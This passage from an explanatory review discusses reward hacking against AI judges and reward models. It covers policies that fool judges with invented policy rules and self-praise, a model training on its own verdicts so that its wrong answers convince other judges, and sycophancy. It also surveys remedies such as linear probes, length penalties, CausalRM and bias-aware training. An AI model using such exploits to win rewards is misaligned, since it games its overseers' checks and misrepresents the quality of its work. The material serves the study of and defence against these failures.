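OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consult safety policies as they think. A judge that has learned to check whether a policy forbids a request could be unusually receptive to an invented policy. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite with a similar design. Its reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter non-reasoning model trained on Reddit votes for short stories. Reasoning judges matched the reference judge's verdicts more often than non-reasoning judges of the same size. But when policies were trained to write stories using these judges, the non-reasoning judges produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of the time, and five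 of the eight differences were statistically clear.

The two studies' results are compatible if a small judge's success depends on how closely its way of reaching a verdict resembles the reference judge's. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the successful judges had copied a reasoning judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge didn't reason, and their reasoning judges learned by reinforcement alone, like the undistilled judges that failed in the earlier study. Raychev and colleagues themselves suggest shared preferences as a possible explanation. The kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

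A check with a different judge gives some support to this explanation. That judge preferred the stories from policies trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42 of 80 pairs, which is consistent with no difference. The reference judge also gave high marks despite a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge began with the same line.

Inheritance can't fully explain the strategy's success, because it also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the small judges. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share training data, so this is weaker evidence of a general flaw than it looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence from several companies' models, though for a simpler kind of deception. Qwen3 4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key,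 and trained on the verdicts. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its new wrong answers also fooled judges not used in the training. Google's Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of Qwen's wrong answers before Qwen's training and 92% after, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 48% to 57%.

Both readings are probably partly right. Distillation seems to determine whether a policy trained against a small judge learns to exploit the large judge's weakness, and some weaknesses are common to many large models. To separate the two effects, researchers could train small judges on one model's reasoning, then have people and another company's model score the policies trained against those judges.

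### When a judge thinks about a false reason

Self-praise is a cue. A policy can attach the same praise to a good answer or a bad one, so the praise has no bearing on which it is. The invented rule is an argument with a false premise, since declining would be the right response if the rule existed.

Liu and colleagues print the reference judge's reasoning about one such answer. The judge accepted the rule, inferred that the refusal was correct, and decided that the answer contained no manipulation. Each step follows from the one before. The judge reasoned about the justification it was given, as people do on the central route, but did not check whether it was true. Unlike the judge that had never seen the Belphin story, it had grounds for doubt, because the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor the judge's own instructions.

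More reasoning did seem to remove some exploits. The tricks that worked on non-reasoning judges failed on the reference judge, which reasons at length. But that judge is also a far larger model, so its size may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues don't describe the tricks in detail, so it isn't clear whether the tricks relied on surface features such as length or formatting.

Zhou's experiment suggests that the kind of thinking matters more than the amount. On a set of 128 problems, the judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain lowered this only to 72%. When the judge could still see the policy's answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, it accepted about 1%.

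If a judge's own answer is independent, and it accepts only answers that match, it can wrongly accept an answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. The rate of false acceptance therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

false acceptance ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Qwen3 4B solved 93% of these problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The actual figure was 72%, so its "recomputed" solutions can't have been independent, and seeing the answer must have biased them towards it. The method also needs a capable judge. On programming problems, the researchers selected whichever of 16 programs the judge rated highest. Writing a solution first reduced an 8B judge's overestimate of the pass rate from 38 percentage points to 23, but raised a 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64.

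A judge's own critique can also mislead it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers about medicine and science against a list of criteria. Some judges wrote a critique before each verdict and others after it. Putting the verdict first trained the best policy, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter judge and in four of eight with a 20-billion-parameter judge. The differences were mostly small. A language model writes in order, so a critique that follows the verdict can't affect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the mistake carries over into its verdict.

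An opponent could challenge a false premise that the judge lets pass. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critic kept the judge's verdicts about as closely tied to the truth as at the start, and peak accuracy rose enough to close about 45% of the gap to training on known correct answers. Weakening the judge made hacking faster, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic offset this.

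These remedies have mostly worked on problems with one right answer. For open-ended requests, Zhou proposes that the judge commit to a rubric in advance. Liu and colleagues used such rubrics, which the reference judge wrote from the user's request alone, but they did not protect a non-reasoning judge. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, GPT-4.1 was instructed to write its own answer before judging, and the policy trained against the pairwise judge still scored 86%. An essay has no single correct version for the judge to match, and a judge that mistakes invented requirements for the user's will probably write its own answer to meet them too.

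## Removing a cue from a reward model and what takes its place

Developers can also find the signal inside a judge's network that carries a cue such as length, and remove it. This works for some cues, but a policy trained on the edited reward may change in other ways, and testing the reward model alone may not reveal those changes.

### Finding a cue inside the network

A reward model computes its score from an internal list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the hidden state. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point. If the points for long answers tend to lie on one side of the points for short ones, then length corresponds to a direction.

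Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such directions with a simple method called a linear probe. They took pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics questions, one concise and one verbose, and recorded the hidden state *h* for each. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

p = (average h of verbose answers − average h of concise answers), scaled to length 1

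They then removed this direction from the hidden state of every new answer:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and α sets how much of it to remove. With α at 1, nothing remains. If the last layer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed list of weights *w*, as it usually does, the new reward is

r′ = r − α (p · h)(w · p)

The correction is therefore how long the answer looks multiplied by how much the reward model rewards length (w · p). If the model penalises length, w · p is negative and the correction raises the scores of long answers, so the same formula works for a bias towards or against length.

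Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the reward was correctness plus half of length. A long wrong answer with length 4 and correctness 1 would score 3, and a short correct one with length 1 and correctness 2 would score 2.5. Removing the length direction would leave scores of 1 and 2, so the correct answer would win.

Probes rarely find such a clean direction. If the probe's direction were (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of length and correctness, removing that direction would also remove some of the reward for correctness. The rewards of two equally long answers that differ by one unit of correctness would then differ by only 0.4 points instead of 1.

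### Which cues a probe can remove

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, and the correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer models were instead less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the probe's direction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct answers for both DeBERTa and these newer models.

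The method also worked on hedging. At first, all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the correction, each model preferred direct answers on questions it could answer and hedged ones on questions it got wrong, which is close to what a judge should do.

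Removing too much of a cue can do harm. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model was right. In one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it at 0.35. The second model's directions evidently carried useful information about the answers as well as a general preference for confidence.

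The corrections did little damage to the models' general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, was 70.1% before the corrections and at least 69.3% after each one. However, the formal test ruled out only losses above five points, which is about the gap between the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly without help, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The models still preferred the answer that agreed with the user on 24% to 63% of questions when the suggestion was wrong, and on 60% to 99.6% when it was right. A good correction would lower the first rate without lowering the second, but the probe could not do this without some tradeoff.

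Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user shares a direction with signals the reward model needs. This is plausible because when the user is right, the agreeing answer is also correct. The fault is agreeing with a user who is wrong. That depends on both whether the answer agrees and whether the user is wrong, and a network may not represent this combination as a single direction.

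They put sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models in the same resistant group. The correlation between an answer's reward and how typical the answer was of a given model averaged about 0.1, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

### Several directions for each cue

AI judges have similar internal directions. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) first had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge. Even the five kinds of positive cue that tended to raise scores added only 0.02 to 0.24 points.

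Xu and colleagues then examined the hidden states of three of the seven judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, and found directions that correspond to cues. To test whether these directions affected the scores, they added a cue's direction to the hidden state for an answer without the cue, and the score fell as if the cue had been there. When they subtracted the direction from the hidden state for an answer with the cue, the score returned to near its original level. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect, so the result does not come from disturbing the network in general.

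They present this as a causal test rather than a remedy. They estimated the directions only from answers whose scores the cue had clearly changed, so the directions describe the bias where it occurs but don't measure how common it is.

Two of their results suggest that removing a cue cleanly would be difficult. In Llama, each cue occupied three to five directions, so removing one direction would leave the others. The cues also overlapped. Steering with a cue's own direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of steering with a different cue's direction, which still had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction. Editing one cue is therefore likely to change the influence of others.

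The directions may be more useful for detecting unfair scores. Xu and colleagues used them to build a simple predictor of which answers the judge would mark down because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used to build it, the predictor ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. A developer could send the flagged answers to another judge.

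### What changes when training starts again

A corrected reward model may look unbiased on a fixed set of answers and still train a worse policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) classifies the possible results by whether the trained policy's answers improve and whether some other cue becomes more or less common in them.

| True quality | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
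|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A simplified case shows when each result occurs. Suppose the learned reward is

a × length + b × confidence + w × quality

but only the quality term is part of the true reward. All three features have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are unrelated. If a developer removes the length term and trains the policy to the optimum, the results differ from those of training on the original reward by

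change in confidence = −ρa/β

change in true reward = −σaw/β

where β is the price of drifting from the starting model. Suppose longer answers hedge more (ρ = −0.4) and are somewhat better (σ = 0.3), with *a* and *w* at 1 and β at 2. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the true reward by 0.15. This is harmful substitution.

Neither formula contains *b*, the reward for confidence, so confidence rises even if the reward model doesn't reward it, much as lists can spread because thorough answers tend to contain them. Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as moving from one cue to another, but here a correlation in the starting model's answers is enough to raise confidence.

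The correlations ρ and σ are also properties of the starting model, not of the reward model or the test data. If longer answers were worse instead of better (σ = −0.3), the same correction would raise the true reward by 0.15. Lamparth and colleagues prove that changing the starting model can produce success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even when the reward model, correction and test data are all fixed.

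A score computed only on the fixed test data cannot distinguish these four results, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. A developer has to optimise policies with and without the correction, then measure quality and the other cues in their answers. Similarly, agreement on a test set did not predict which of the reasoning judges a policy would exploit during training.

### An experiment with a length penalty

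Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and a penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, for 600 steps each, then asked them general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The policies had to write an answer and state the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check the policies' general ability. The last row of the table shows how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

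| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The policies trained with the penalty became more confident as they became less accurate, which fits harmful substitution. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty seems to have caused the decline in accuracy.

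However, overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the additional 19 points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher stated confidence. With four policies per setting, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain.

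Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges, which take up words, and that the reward model favoured the more confident answers that remained. This is plausible, since Fein and colleagues found that every reward model they tested preferred direct answers to hedged ones. But neither group measured whether the Skywork model scored the more confident answers from this training higher, so the mechanism is still a conjecture. It also doesn't by itself explain why the policies forgot facts or failed to give them.

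The policies did not become significantly more sycophantic, although there was some reason to expect it. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty could favour agreement on prompts like these. The training experiment instead tested whether a policy held to a factual answer under pressure, and the starting model already gave way so often that sycophancy had little room to increase.

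Miao and colleagues, whose earlier work Lamparth and colleagues discuss, used the same kind of penalty with other models and saw overcautious refusals. They did not count how often policies trained without the penalty refused in the same way, so this is only suggestive evidence that the penalty caused the refusals. If it did, the cue that replaces length depends on the models involved.

### Useful content that a length correction removes

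A per-token penalty lowers the scores of a padded answer and a complete answer of the same length equally, although only the padded one should lose points. This is consistent with the formula for the true reward, under which removing the reward for length makes the policy worse whenever longer answers tend to be better.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found signs of this in five, where true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, the evidence came from their own re-tests. The papers on another 12 reported better policies but did not measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a policy's answers.

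One of the methods they re-tested, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward over a large set of answers, then subtracts the curve's prediction from each answer's score. This reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a collection of chat prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

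The method can produce this result because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and a hard question has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 2. Length makes no difference within either question, yet rewards in the pooled data rise by about 0.24 per 100 words. Subtracting this trend makes the longer answer to each question score about 0.24 less than the shorter one, a bias against longer answers that the original rewards did not have.

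Policies learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the new bias matters. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores to pick the best of many answers, quality on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

The probe did better in the same kind of test. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose from 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, the probe reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the chosen answers for four of the five models. However, Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, and they used the rival method with one standard setting for every model, as in its original implementation. Tuning it for each model might give better results.

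A developer can check whether a correction is merely too strong by trying weaker versions of it. If removing half of the reward for length improves the policy and removing all of it makes the policy worse, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes the policy worse, length was probably a proxy for useful content that the reward could not otherwise measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend publishing results for the whole range of strengths.

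### Training a reward model to separate the cue

Probes and penalties correct an existing reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which instead trains the reward model to split the information in its hidden state into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part only. This method doesn't need a list of cues.

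Three further components control the split. A small adversary network learns to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. Another small network reconstructs the original hidden state from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information.

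CausalRM agreed with human choices in 72.3% of conversation pairs, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On conversation data from other sources, CausalRM agreed in 62.3% of pairs and the standard model in 59.7%. In mathematics, policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard model. The CausalRM policies' accuracy also kept pace with the predicted reward during training, while policies trained with the other reward models lost accuracy to varying degrees.

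To test whether CausalRM resists a misleading cue, Yang and colleagues planted one in the training data. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to chosen and rejected answers equally often, so it no longer indicated which answer people had preferred. The standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than when it was trained on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. They call this a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is a much simpler cue than agreement with a mistaken user.

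It isn't clear why the phrase affected CausalRM so little. CausalRM's training separates information by whether it predicts the raters' choices, not by whether it caused them. If the phrase was added to chosen and rejected answers independently, then in training pairs where only one answer had it, that answer was chosen about 94% of the time. Because the phrase predicted choices so well, the training objective should have kept it in the part that sets the reward. The limit on information may have helped, but a rival method with a similar limit lost 4.0 points. The same problem would arise with real votes, because a cue that raters like will also predict their choices.

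Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, change the training examples instead. Their *bias-aware training* adds rejected answers that contain a known cue, so that the judge does better by ignoring the cue than by following it. They train AI judges on these examples with reinforcement learning, and reward models with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate the scores of better and worse answers. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability.

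This method can overcorrect. If a cue appears mostly in rejected answers, a judge can learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it, as some newer reward models seem to have done with length. The training examples should therefore include both good and bad answers with the cue. The training and the benchmark also use the same list of biases, so success on the benchmark is little evidence of how the judge handles other cues.

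Developers can build a reward from separate scores for the items in a written rubric, such as accuracy, clarity and sycophancy, and fit the weight of each score to human votes. If voters prefer responses that agree with them, the fitted weight for sycophancy can be positive even when the rubric discourages sycophancy. Developers can prevent this with a sign constraint, which requires the weight to be zero or negative.

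If fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss would give sycophancy a positive weight, a sign constraint that forbids this sets the weight to exactly zero. Sycophancy then no longer raises the reward directly, but it doesn't lower it either. The data still include the votes that responses won by agreeing with the user, so the weights of related items, such as warmth, may rise to account for them. The weight on lists rose in this way when LMSYS left length out of its analysis of chat votes. A sign constraint can therefore cause substitution while the developer is fitting the reward, before any policy trains on it.

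### The need to name the cue

Most of these methods require someone to identify the cue first. A probe needs pairs of answers that differ in the cue and little else. A length penalty needs a cue that a program can count, and bias-aware training needs a list of cues and a way to write them into answers. A sign constraint needs a score for the cue and a decision about whether more of it is good or bad. CausalRM needs none of this, but it relies on the raters' choices containing enough information to separate good reasons from bad ones, which they don't when raters consistently favour a cue.

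Some cues are hard to anticipate. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of the Skywork reward model used in the length experiment. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a strong AI judge's verdicts. Ten of the 17 features they examined raised the reward even though the judge's verdicts were unfavorable. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

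Automated searches like this one and BiasScope can lengthen the list, but they depend on another model to identify bad features, and that model may miss the same flaws as the reward model. They also test answers that the searcher wrote, and a policy may never learn to produce triple spaces even if the reward model scores them highly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers of policies trained from two or more starting models. Even if none of the three gets worse, the policy may have learned a cue that nobody measured.
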